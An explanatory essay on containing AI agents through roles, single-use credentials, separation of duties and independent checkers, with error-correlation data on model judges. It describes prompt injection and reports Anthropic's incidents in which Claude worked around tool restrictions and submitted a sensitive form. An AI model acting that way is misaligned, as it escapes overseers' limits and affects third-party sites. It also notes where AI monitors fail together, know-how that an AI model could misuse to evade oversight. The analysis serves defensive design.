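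Dividing the records among several copies does not help if the copies share their answers. In Vanagas and colleagues' framework, users who pool a model's outputs gain the union of their access. The researchers calculated this union for their restricted settings and found it equal or close to the unrestricted model, because each setting had turned down different parts of the network. An institution would therefore need to check what a group can learn as well as what each member can. AI agents routinely work in such groups. One copy often hands out work to others and collects the results, so it may have material from every compartment in its context.

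### Withholding a skill

A supplier's account number is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen it cannot work it out. Skills are harder to withhold. Much of hacking, for example, is reading code closely and noticing mistakes, which a model can learn from ordinary programming.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit this skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 with a plan to publish the full weights by November 4. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without these cuts and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

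The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and may have kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks, so this was not a clean test of filtering. But even with that knowledge, K3 could solve only a third of the tasks, so most of the later gain presumably came from getting better at programming in general.

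Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls it nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general capabilities without degrading the model. That is probably close to the truth for a skill like hacking, but it seems too pessimistic for narrow subjects, given the results of gradient routing. Those results came from small models, though, the largest of which had about 1/600 as many parameters as Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion.

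At the wholesaler, the copy of the model that repairs the payment software has to be able to recognize flaws that would let someone redirect a payment. Recognizing such a flaw is a large part of exploiting it, so the firm cannot remove the dangerous skill without losing the useful one. Instead, the firm has to limit what the copy can do, for example by keeping it out of the live payment system.

### Erasing what a copy has read

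In one respect, need-to-know is easier to enforce on a model than on a person. Nobody can make a person forget a file they have read, but when a copy of a model has finished with a file, the operator can erase that copy's context. The next copy then starts from the same weights, with no trace of the file.

Because an AI model's context can be erased, an agency could give it brief access that would be reckless to give a person. A copy could search all ten compartments for a suspect's name and tell an analyst only which office to call. The agency would then erase the copy's context. The analyst would learn that a relevant file exists without seeing its contents. Before September 11, people often could not find out that such a file existed. Even knowing that it exists reveals something, so the agency would have to limit who could ask and how often.

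However, users often want a system that remembers, because explaining everything again each morning is tiresome. Many agents therefore have persistent memory, meaning notes that one session saves and later sessions load. Suppose a copy helps the wholesaler's owner look into a complaint about Ben and saves a note that he is under investigation. The next day, Ben asks another copy about his schedule. If this copy loads that note, it may tell him about the investigation, even though the operator erased the first copy's context as planned.

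German mentions two other ways confidential text can outlast a session. It may remain in a provider's temporary storage, or a company may use it to train later models. Training is worse because it moves text from one copy's context into weights that every copy of the next model will share.

Logs are harder to give up than memory because monitoring depends on them. If Anthropic had erased every session immediately, it could not have gone back and found its models' intrusions into outside systems. But if an institution keeps every transcript in one shared log, that log contains secrets from all its compartments, and whoever runs the monitoring, a job roughly like Edward Snowden's, can read them.

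One compromise is to label each log and memory file according to everything that was in the session's context. A copy working for Ben then could not load the owner's note, and an auditor would need permission for the sessions he reviewed. The institution could also delete the logs after a fixed period. Labeling works well for short jobs, but an agent that works for months across many compartments will collect all their labels, until hardly anyone may read its notes. Its operator can prevent that by starting a new copy for each job, but will lose some useful notes.

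## Can permissions and separated duties keep an AI agent within its role?

The wholesaler cannot remove the skill of finding payment flaws from the model copy that repairs its payment software, so it has to control what that copy can access. The same is true of every other job it gives a model. An agent's role consists of its account, the account's permissions and tools, and the points at which it has to wait for someone else's approval.

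### Four agents in an accounts office

An agent needs its own account. If it uses an employee's login, it can do whatever the employee is allowed to do, and the logs record its actions under the employee's name. In July 2026, Microsoft advised firms to give each agent a dedicated identity, with a written purpose and a named human owner who handles approvals and incidents.

An agent's account can last for years, but Microsoft recommends giving it a minimal permanent role and adding more powerful permissions only while a job requires them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes one way to do this. When someone gives an agent a job, the system creates a task token, a small piece of data recording who asked for the work, which agent is doing it and what the job allows. The agent's software then exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that allows one kind of action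 on one resource.

Suppose the wholesaler hands the four jobs in its accounts office, which Asha, Ben, Carla and Dmitri used to do, to four agents.

| Agent | What its tools let it do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Read suppliers' forms and propose new bank details | Put the details into use, which takes the finance manager's approval |
| Approval agent | Read orders, delivery notes and invoices, and approve an invoice | Edit those documents or send money |
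| Payment agent | Request payment of one approved invoice | Change the amount or the account |
| Reconciliation agent | Read the bank statement and the ledger, and report differences | Alter the ledger or the logs |

When the $8,000 bill for saucepans arrives, the approval agent compares it with the order and the delivery note and approves it. The payment agent receives a credential that expires after ten minutes and allows only one payment of $8,000 to the account on file. The payment software checks the credential again before any money leaves, because Microsoft warns against systems that rely on an earlier system's check.

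The one-payment limit matters more than the ten-minute limit. Suppose the payment agent instead had standing permission to send up to $10,000 at a time. A dishonest clerk with that permission might make a few payments before a colleague noticed, but an agent could make 1,000 in an hour, sending $10 million without any payment exceeding $10,000. OpenAI suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome an agent can cause before someone else has to make a decision. That is at least $10 million with the standing permission and $8,000 with the single-use credential.

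Limits on amounts and recipients don't prevent every kind of overreach. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices aren't held up. The vendor may be approved and the price within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Baier's babysitter made much the same mistake with his purple paint. The wholesaler's payment agent could not renew the subscription, because its credential works only for one approved invoice and the renewal has no invoice.

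### Where the guidance differs

Microsoft worries most about administrators giving agents too many permissions. In the typical case it describes, a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than the fixes require because that is quicker than designing a new role. Nobody later removes the extra permissions. Permissions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together, as when one agent can use the firm's email, files, support tickets and code. Microsoft therefore wants separate roles for reading and writing, and regular reviews of what an agent's permissions allow in combination.

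OpenAI puts more weight on placing each check as close as possible to the harm it is meant to prevent, so a limit on payments belongs in the payment system and a ban on unsafe code changes belongs in the code repository. OpenAI also points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Shutting down the payment agent may leave behind a credential that still works, and canceling the credential may not stop a job already under way.

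Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) is the most doubtful about access controls. It recommends permissions for each task and identities that an agent's software can prove cryptographically, but warns that traditional controls won't prevent agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold. The approval agent, for instance, is supposed to approve invoices, and no permission setting can ensure that it approves only the right ones. The paper therefore also recommends monitoring, on the assumption that an attacker has already got in.

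These are mostly differences of emphasis. All three companies also sell AI products that customers will adopt more readily if they think agents can be contained, so their agreement is weak evidence that the method works. A public standard is still some way off. NIST asked for comments on agent identity in February 2026, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that it received more than 600 formal responses. In November it was still planning a project to demonstrate the methods. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

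### Instructions and enforced limits

If the wholesaler skipped most of this and just told the payment agent to pay only approved invoices, a capable model would usually comply, but not always. The instruction is just text in the agent's context, alongside invoices, emails and web pages that other people wrote, and the model's response depends on all of it. An outsider can exploit this by planting instructions in material the model will read, which is called prompt injection. The model can also misunderstand the instruction or find a reason why it doesn't apply. Because the model has to interpret the rule itself, anything that distorts its judgment about a payment can also distort its judgment about the rule.

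A limit enforced by separate software does not depend on the model's judgment. If the payment system rejects any account that isn't on file, a forged email may persuade the agent to request a payment to a thief, but the request will fail. OpenAI, which calls instructions alone "a weak defense", gives a similar example from programming. An agent fixing a bug finds an instruction in the code repository to switch off a security test. The agent may follow it and propose the change, but it has no permission to merge code and the repository's rules block the change, so the firm loses only some time.

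In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) compared telling models to seek approval for dangerous actions with enforcing checks outside the model. The outside checks stopped far more of those actions but also blocked some legitimate work.

An enforced limit works only if it actually exists. In the cybersecurity break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the models were told that a barrier separated them from the internet, but there was none. Whoever wrote that statement presumably believed it was true.

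Software can also enforce only what someone can state precisely. It can enforce "pay no more than $8,000" but not "don't commit us to anything unusual." For vague rules like the latter, the firm has to rely on the agent's instructions, a person's review, or another model that looks for problems. OpenAI accepts using such a model for advice, but says it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

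### Separating a model's advice from authority

Financial firms have a strong reason to separate judgment sharply from permission. In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) propose that a model should never have authority to carry out a transaction. The model would only fill in a structured request with details such as the amount, recipient and purpose. A separate program with fixed rules would compare the request with the firm's current policy, the agent's assignment and any approvals that the policy requires. If everything matched, the program would issue a token for that one request.

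Write I for the request, τ for the token and h(I) for a hash of the request, a short code that changes if anyone alters a detail. At time t, the payment system carries out the request only if

τ is genuine, τ matches h(I), t < expiry time, and nobody has used τ before.

The second condition prevents someone from getting approval for a payment to the saucepan manufacturer and then changing the account number. The last one prevents the same approval from paying the bill twice. The model can attach an explanation of why the payment is a good idea, which the firm may want to read afterward. The program that issues tokens ignores this explanation, so a persuasive argument has no effect on whether the payment goes through.

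Gong and colleagues tested the design on 36 invented attacks across four areas of finance, along with eight legitimate requests. All 36 attacks succeeded when the simulated agent could reach the payment system directly. A second version put common checks in the software that coordinates the agent. These checks caught excessive amounts and missing approvals, but 20 attacks still succeeded, including every request altered after it was checked. No attacks succeeded when authority was fully separated. All three versions accepted the eight legitimate requests.

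The test used no live model, and Gong and colleagues say that perfect scores are to be expected when a check is mandatory. The test shows that the parts work together, but not how many attacks on a real bank would take a form the designers had not anticipated, or how often fixed rules would delay legitimate business. If the program that issues tokens fails, payments stop, so a firm also needs a manual procedure prepared in advance.

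Even a flawless version of Gong and colleagues' system would not stop a supplier and an employee from inflating prices together. Gong and colleagues list several things the system has to take on trust, including whether the person who approved a payment understood it and whether the goods arrived. Clark and Wilson left the check on whether goods arrived to an employee at the loading dock.

### Two accounts, one model

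An agent's behavior depends on the documents it reads, so anyone who can change the wholesaler's payment policy has some of the power to make payments. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling which documents agents may rely on. In the paper's hypothetical example, a purchasing agent approves a vendor under a rule the firm had replaced long before, because a search returned the old version and nothing marked it as out of date.

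In ContextNest, agents see only published documents, and nobody may publish their own draft. If α(v) is the author of version v and p(v) is the party who publishes it, the rule is

p(v) ≠ α(v).

The system enforces this in the interface that every program must use to change a document's status, so hiding or adding a button on someone's screen makes no difference. Even a user with the right to approve other people's work cannot approve her own. (The rule is off by default. A firm has to switch on the "governed" mode, and otherwise new documents count as approved as soon as they exist.)

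The symbols α(v) and p(v) stand for accounts, which Sulpovar and colleagues say are typically identified by an email address. Suppose the wholesaler creates one address for an agent that drafts payment policies and another for an agent that reviews them, and runs the same model behind both. The addresses differ, so the system accepts the approval. Write m(a) for the model behind account a. The rule allows m(p(v)) = m(α(v)), and a firm that objects to this has to add a second rule,

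m(p(v)) ≠ m(α(v)),

and keep a reliable register of which model is behind each account. The rule also allows one person to own both accounts and write the instructions for both agents.

The same ambiguity affects k, the number of parties that a task requires. To pay a new supplier in the agents' version of the accounts office, someone must propose the bank details, put them into use, approve the invoice and release the money. Four accounts hold those permissions, so k is 4 if each account counts as a party. If the supplier, approval and payment agents run on one model and count as one party, k is 2 (the model and the finance manager). If the finance manager also owns the three agents and can change their instructions, she can make the payment alone, so k is 1. Whether copies of one model should count as one party is a separate question, which a firm will miss if it counts only accounts.

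Advice to firms already includes approval by another agent. OpenAI mentions "guardian agents" that can quickly evaluate and authorize what other agents do. SpruceID, a company that sells identity technology, told NIST that an agent needing more access should ask a human or "another authorized agent." In both cases, the approving agent could be a second copy of the model that made the request.

### Amazon's outage and Claude on real websites

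In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour outage the previous December by deleting and recreating a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's account of the story, Amazon's cloud division had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and given them the same permissions. The engineers made the changes without the approval from a second person that Amazon would normally require. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior employee who called that outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

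Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the December interruption to an engineer's misconfigured role, a mistake it says could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the claim of a second outage in its cloud business entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts.

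Amazon may well be right that the permissions were at fault, but that doesn't justify letting an agent inherit them. An engineer can hold an excessive permission for years without using it, perhaps without knowing about it, while an agent trying to finish a job may use it within hours. A request for authorization also doesn't involve a second person if it goes to the engineer who gave Kiro the job. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which does involve a second person, but The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by agents.

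Anthropic's incidents are more worrying in one respect, because the models ran into limits and did not stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and the company's own work, including some sites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world effects and judged them much less serious than the earlier break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

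Some of the restrictions were limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages. A fixed set of tools is supposed to confine an agent, but this set had a gap, and a model trained to finish tasks is good at finding gaps. In another group of cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. That is harder to prevent with permissions, because an agent that can use a website for legitimate work can often submit its forms too. An operator would have to block forms altogether or have someone approve each submission.

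Anthropic took the blunter step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects the websites but may make the tests less informative, since a model may more easily recognize an imitation of the web as a test.

### Can an agent do an employee's work without an employee's access?

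The main objection to narrow roles is that they would make agents much less useful. A bank can confine its customers with software alone because they need only a few functions, which the bank knows in advance. But its engineers read logs, run commands and change programs in combinations that nobody could have listed beforehand, so the bank gives them broad access and relies on colleagues to review what they do. Agents that take over engineers' work will presumably need equally broad access, and there may be as many agents as there are customers, which would make it hard for colleagues to review them all.

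This seems right about the direction of the pressure on firms. A team that gives its agent full access will often finish sooner than one that doesn't, unless something goes wrong. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can drive employees to tools with fewer controls. Microsoft describes teams that grant an administrator's role to get a trial project moving and never withdraw it.

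But firms would also get more out of their human programmers in the short run by giving them all full control of the live systems, and most firms don't. Agents are in some ways easier to restrict than people. Employees hate filing requests for access, while an agent can file hundreds a day with almost no effort. Employees also need some variety and a view of the whole business, whereas a firm can start a new copy of an agent for each small job and give it only the access that job requires. Over a month, the agents together may work on everything an engineer would, though no single agent ever has access to all of it.

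This works well for paying invoices, because every payment needs the same few permissions. It works less well when finding out what to do is most of the job. Suppose payments to Canadian suppliers fail every other Friday. The cause might be in the payment program, the bank's interface, the exchange rates or a list of public holidays, and the programmer copy can't tell which of these it needs to see until it has looked at several. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper on which NIST sought comments, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed."

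A partial answer is to let the copy read all four systems, with account numbers blanked out, and then ask for permission to change one file. This prevents most of the damage a confused agent could do, but it gives up much of the protection of need-to-know restrictions. Booth and colleagues also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has gathered from several sources, which is the same problem as with the submarine and the frozen food.

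Even a narrow permission can be dangerous. If the bug is in the program that sends the money, the copy needs permission to change that program, and the same permission would let it make a harmful change. The firm then depends on the reviewer to understand the code well enough to see what is wrong with the change.

Reviewing also takes time. Suppose a larger company has 50 programming agents, each of which asks for 40 permissions a day, and a competent person needs three minutes to consider each request. That comes to 2,000 requests and 100 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than 12 full-time reviewers. The company can require approval only for high-stakes actions, if it can identify them in advance. It can let its reviewers hurry, but then they will probably approve requests they have not properly considered, like the nurses who signed for doses they had not calculated. Or it can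 have another copy of the model review the requests, since the model reads quickly and is available at any hour.

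## Do two copies of one model count as two people?

A second copy of the model could work through 2,000 requests a day without tiring, but it is worth running only if it catches errors the first copy missed. Ben and Carla each occasionally overlook a wrong account number, but seldom the same one, because Ben hurries before lunch and Carla finds German invoices hard to read. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so if one misses an error in an invoice, the other may well miss it too.

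### What a second checker adds

Suppose one checker misses a fraction p of faulty payments, and a second checker, equally good, goes over the same payments. A faulty payment gets through only if both miss it, and the chance of that is

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if learning that one checker missed a payment gives no clue about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same payments. The first term, p², is the chance that two unrelated checkers happen to miss the same payment, just as the chance of rolling two sixes is 1/6 × 1/6. The second term is the penalty for being alike. Its factor p(1 − p) is the variance of one checker's misses, and also the largest possible penalty, since p² + p(1 − p) = p. The correlation sets how much of that penalty the firm pays. (Statisticians define r as P(both miss) − p², divided by p(1 − p), so the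 formula is only the definition rearranged.)

If each checker misses 5 percent of faults, one checker lets through 500 of every 10,000 faulty payments. The table shows the results for two checkers.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Faulty payments let through, of 10,000 | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 500 | 100% |

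At r = 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first missed. At r = 0.6, it catches 190 faulty payments that the first let through, which may well be worth the cost. But 310 faulty payments would still get past both checkers, while a firm that assumed the checkers were independent would expect only 25.

The formula doesn't depend on why the misses coincide. Even two people who have never met will have positively correlated misses if some faults are hard for anyone to see.

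### Ariane 5 and 27 programs

Engineers have long known that an identical backup can fail for the same reason as the original. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, with two inertial reference systems, which track a rocket's position and motion. One was in use, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the official inquiry, both failed at the same time, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

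The software came largely from Ariane 4, a rocket that gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5, a number related to that speed grew too large for the space set aside for it, and the system shut down. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. It would have been good protection against a broken part, because parts seldom break at the same moment, but it was no protection against a programming error that both systems shared. Failures in the two systems therefore had a correlation near 0 for broken parts and of 1 for shared programming errors.

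An obvious remedy is to have different people write the backup's software. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the project with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

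Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, including programs from different universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the chosen point at the end or in the middle. The programmers hadn't copied each other, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had given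 them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Knight and Leveson had studied only one small problem. They concluded that running several versions of a program may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method objected anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing the work inaccurately. The method was mostly too expensive outside safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that AI has made code cheap. If one model writes every version, though, the versions would probably differ less than the 27 students' programs did.

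### How alike are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent for random choices. These percentages are rates of agreement, not values of r. Models from the same developer agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

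Later studies report correlations directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge other models' answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time on a standard test. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine slightly older models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts of real events, and *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) covers practical calculations.

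| Source | Task | Correlation between models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.56 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same, on a second dataset about safety | 0.60 |
| Kohli | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.16 to 0.60, average 0.39 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting events | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| *The ORCA Benchmark* | Practical calculations | 0.38 to 0.65 |

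The value of 0.6 in the payment example is therefore realistic, and it comes from models with *different* weights.

Kohli also converts correlations into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The nine models in Kohli's main test were worth 2.2 votes. Two models with a correlation of 0.6 would be worth 1.25. This measures information and does not predict how accurate a panel will be, as Hossain and colleagues point out, but it does show how little a unanimous verdict can mean. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same quality.

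People aren't independent either. Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same tasks would be worth only four to six independent votes, which is still about twice as many as the nine models are worth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

When errors are this similar, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of them, but it was often outnumbered. A firm that wants to catch bad payments can avoid this problem by letting any one checker stop a payment, but it then has to deal with every checker's false alarms.

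The correlation also varies a lot with the task. For models from the Claude and Gemini families, it was 0.60 in Kohli's test and 0.74 in forecasting, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports 0.12 across 62 tasks. The model versions differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, the wholesaler would have to measure the correlation on invoices rather than rely on a figure from other tasks.

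### Grading one's own work

A reviewer can also be too generous to work that resembles its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Barring a model from grading its own answers therefore does not remove this bias.

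Much of this can be explained without favoritism. A wrong answer looks right to a judge that would have given the same one, so Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. Stories have no wrong answers to share, which may be why Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models grading stories only slightly favored their own family.

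Greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more advanced models were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more so. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Whether they favored their own style or just shared the blind spots of whatever had produced the work, the wholesaler faces a similar risk. If it asks one copy to choose between another copy's bug fix and an engineer's better one, it may get the worse fix along with a confident review.

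### Slips and blind spots

But two copies are not perfectly correlated, because their contexts and their random choices of words can differ. To see how much this helps, let m be the chance that a copy misses one particular faulty payment. Two copies that run separately with the same instructions both miss it with a chance of m². Averaged over all faulty payments, that comes to p² plus the variance of m, so for copies of one model

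r = variance of m ÷ p(1 − p).

The correlation is therefore high when a model always misses certain faults and never misses others, and low when it is about equally likely to slip on any of them. Suppose a model misses about 5 percent of faults for one of two reasons:

| Kind of model | One copy misses | Two copies both miss | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly blind spots: always misses 4 faults in 100, and misses each of the rest 1% of the time | 4.96% | 4.01% | 0.80 |
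| Mostly slips: always misses 1 fault in 100, and misses each of the rest 4% of the time | 4.96% | 1.16% | 0.19 |

In both cases, a second copy removes nearly all the slips but none of the blind spots, so ten copies of the first model would still miss 4 percent. Using a second copy is like having the same clerk check the invoice again with no memory of the first check, which is likely to catch a misread digit but not a misunderstanding.

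The wholesaler can find out fairly easily which kind of model it has by running the same few hundred faulty invoices past the approval agent twice and checking whether the same ones get through.

Differences in context can lower the correlation further. A copy that has worked on a bug for hours may have based all its work on a wrong early assumption that a fresh copy would not start with. Small differences in training also seem to matter, at least for small models. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. That is well below 1, though such judges make many mistakes, some of which are probably close to guesses.

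### Another prompt

Changing the second copy's instructions takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' word choice more random. The nine judges were still worth about 2.2 votes after these changes, and only 1.9 when Kohli asked them to reason step by step. But every judge got the same new instructions, so these results don't show what happens when two copies get different ones.

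Hossain and colleagues came closer to testing that by having five small models judge answers in two ways, comparing two answers directly and scoring each one first. A model's two sets of verdicts shared fewer errors than the verdicts of different models did on one dataset, but considerably more on another. A firm could reasonably try using one model in both ways, but it should not count on this to reduce shared errors.

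Instructions can at least direct a copy's attention. "Compare the account number with the one on the last paid invoice" may prevent a slip that "check this invoice" would not, though instructions cannot supply knowledge that the weights lack. The second copy should also reach its own verdict before seeing the first copy's verdict or explanation. Otherwise its check will be primed, as the nurses' checks were.

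### Another developer's model

Even replacing one of the copies with another company's model seems to add little independence. In Kohli's test, pairs of models from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. In Hossain and colleagues' work, the leading models were about as correlated across companies as within one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model shared more errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The checks that helped most in that study paired a cautious model with a decisive one, whatever their families, though the study compared only six arrangements.

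Models with different names can also make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found two models, one sold by Google and the other by a company called Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. If a firm required different models to write and approve a document, this pair could satisfy the rule. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting developers.

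A weaker model can be a better second checker than another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models, which were wrong about a third of the time. Suppose those figures held for faulty payments, and the first checker, a leading model, missed 5 percent. Adding a second leading model that also misses 5 percent, with an error correlation of 0.56, would leave 2.9 percent of faults undetected. Adding a small model instead would leave 2.4 percent, although it misses almost seven times as many faults by itself. The small model would also object to many correct payments, so the firm would need a cheap way to deal with them. When the models voted on the standard test, a panel of 11 strong and weak models reached 91.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone.

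There is still a good reason to use models from two developers. These studies measured ordinary mistakes on test questions, which are common enough to count. A faulty update or a hidden trigger phrase in one company's model would affect every copy of that model on the same day, but probably not a competitor's model. Nobody has good data on how often such rare faults coincide, but two developers' models seem less likely to share them than to share a difficulty with German invoices.

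### Another record

Every remedy so far changes the reviewer but not the evidence the reviewer sees. If a dishonest supplier bills for 400 saucepans and delivers 300, the invoice may still look correct. Ten careful people could study it and approve it, but one person who compared it with the loading dock's count would stop the payment.

Suppose that 20 percent of faulty payments leave no trace in the invoice, and that a reader misses 5 percent of the faults that do show. Suppose also that the loading dock's record fails to show a different, unrelated 20 percent, and that a reader misses 5 percent of the faults it does show. Any reader who finds a fault can stop the payment.

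| Who checks | Faulty payments caught |
|---|---|
| One copy reads the invoice | 76% |
| A hundred independent people read the invoice | 80% |
| Two copies that share every lapse read one record each | 91% |
| Two independent people read one record each | 94% |

However many readers check the invoice, they can't get past 80 percent with it alone. Two copies with a second record do much better, even on the pessimistic assumption that they always lapse together. In this example, separate evidence matters far more than separate minds. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports an experiment on payment approval in which counting the independent records behind a set of approvals worked better than counting the votes, and adding a program with fixed rules helped.

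Accountants have long worked this way, and their method is easier than most to apply to copies of a model because an operator decides exactly what each copy can read. It also follows the need-to-know principle, since the copy that reads the dock's count doesn't need the invoice price.

But the records have to be independent. If the supplier fills in the delivery note and the dock worker signs it without counting, the information in both the note and the invoice comes from the supplier. The same is true if an agent copies figures from the invoice into the delivery record to save time. Some decisions also have no second record. Two reviewers of a change to the payment software see the same code, although one could run it on last month's payments while the other reads it.

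### Fixed rules and people

A fixed-rule program, such as the payment system's check on account numbers, fails very differently from a language model. No email can persuade it, but it misses anything its rules don't cover, such as an odd reason for haste in an otherwise ordinary request. A language model is fairly good at noticing such things, so the two work well together.

Ariane 5's software was also a fixed-rule program, and the rocket was destroyed after both copies followed the same rule. At the wholesaler, the rules may be written by the model copy that maintains the payment software. If so, any misunderstanding in the weights about, say, partial deliveries could affect both the approval agent's judgment and the rule meant to catch its errors. A person should therefore at least write the test cases.

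People's mistakes differ most from a model's, but people are slow and expensive. They can also lose their independence without noticing. If the finance manager only reads the approval agent's summary before clicking "approve", she will miss whatever the summary leaves out, and the correlation between her misses and the agent's will approach 1, however differently she thinks. She does better if she opens the order and the invoice herself and decides before reading the summary.

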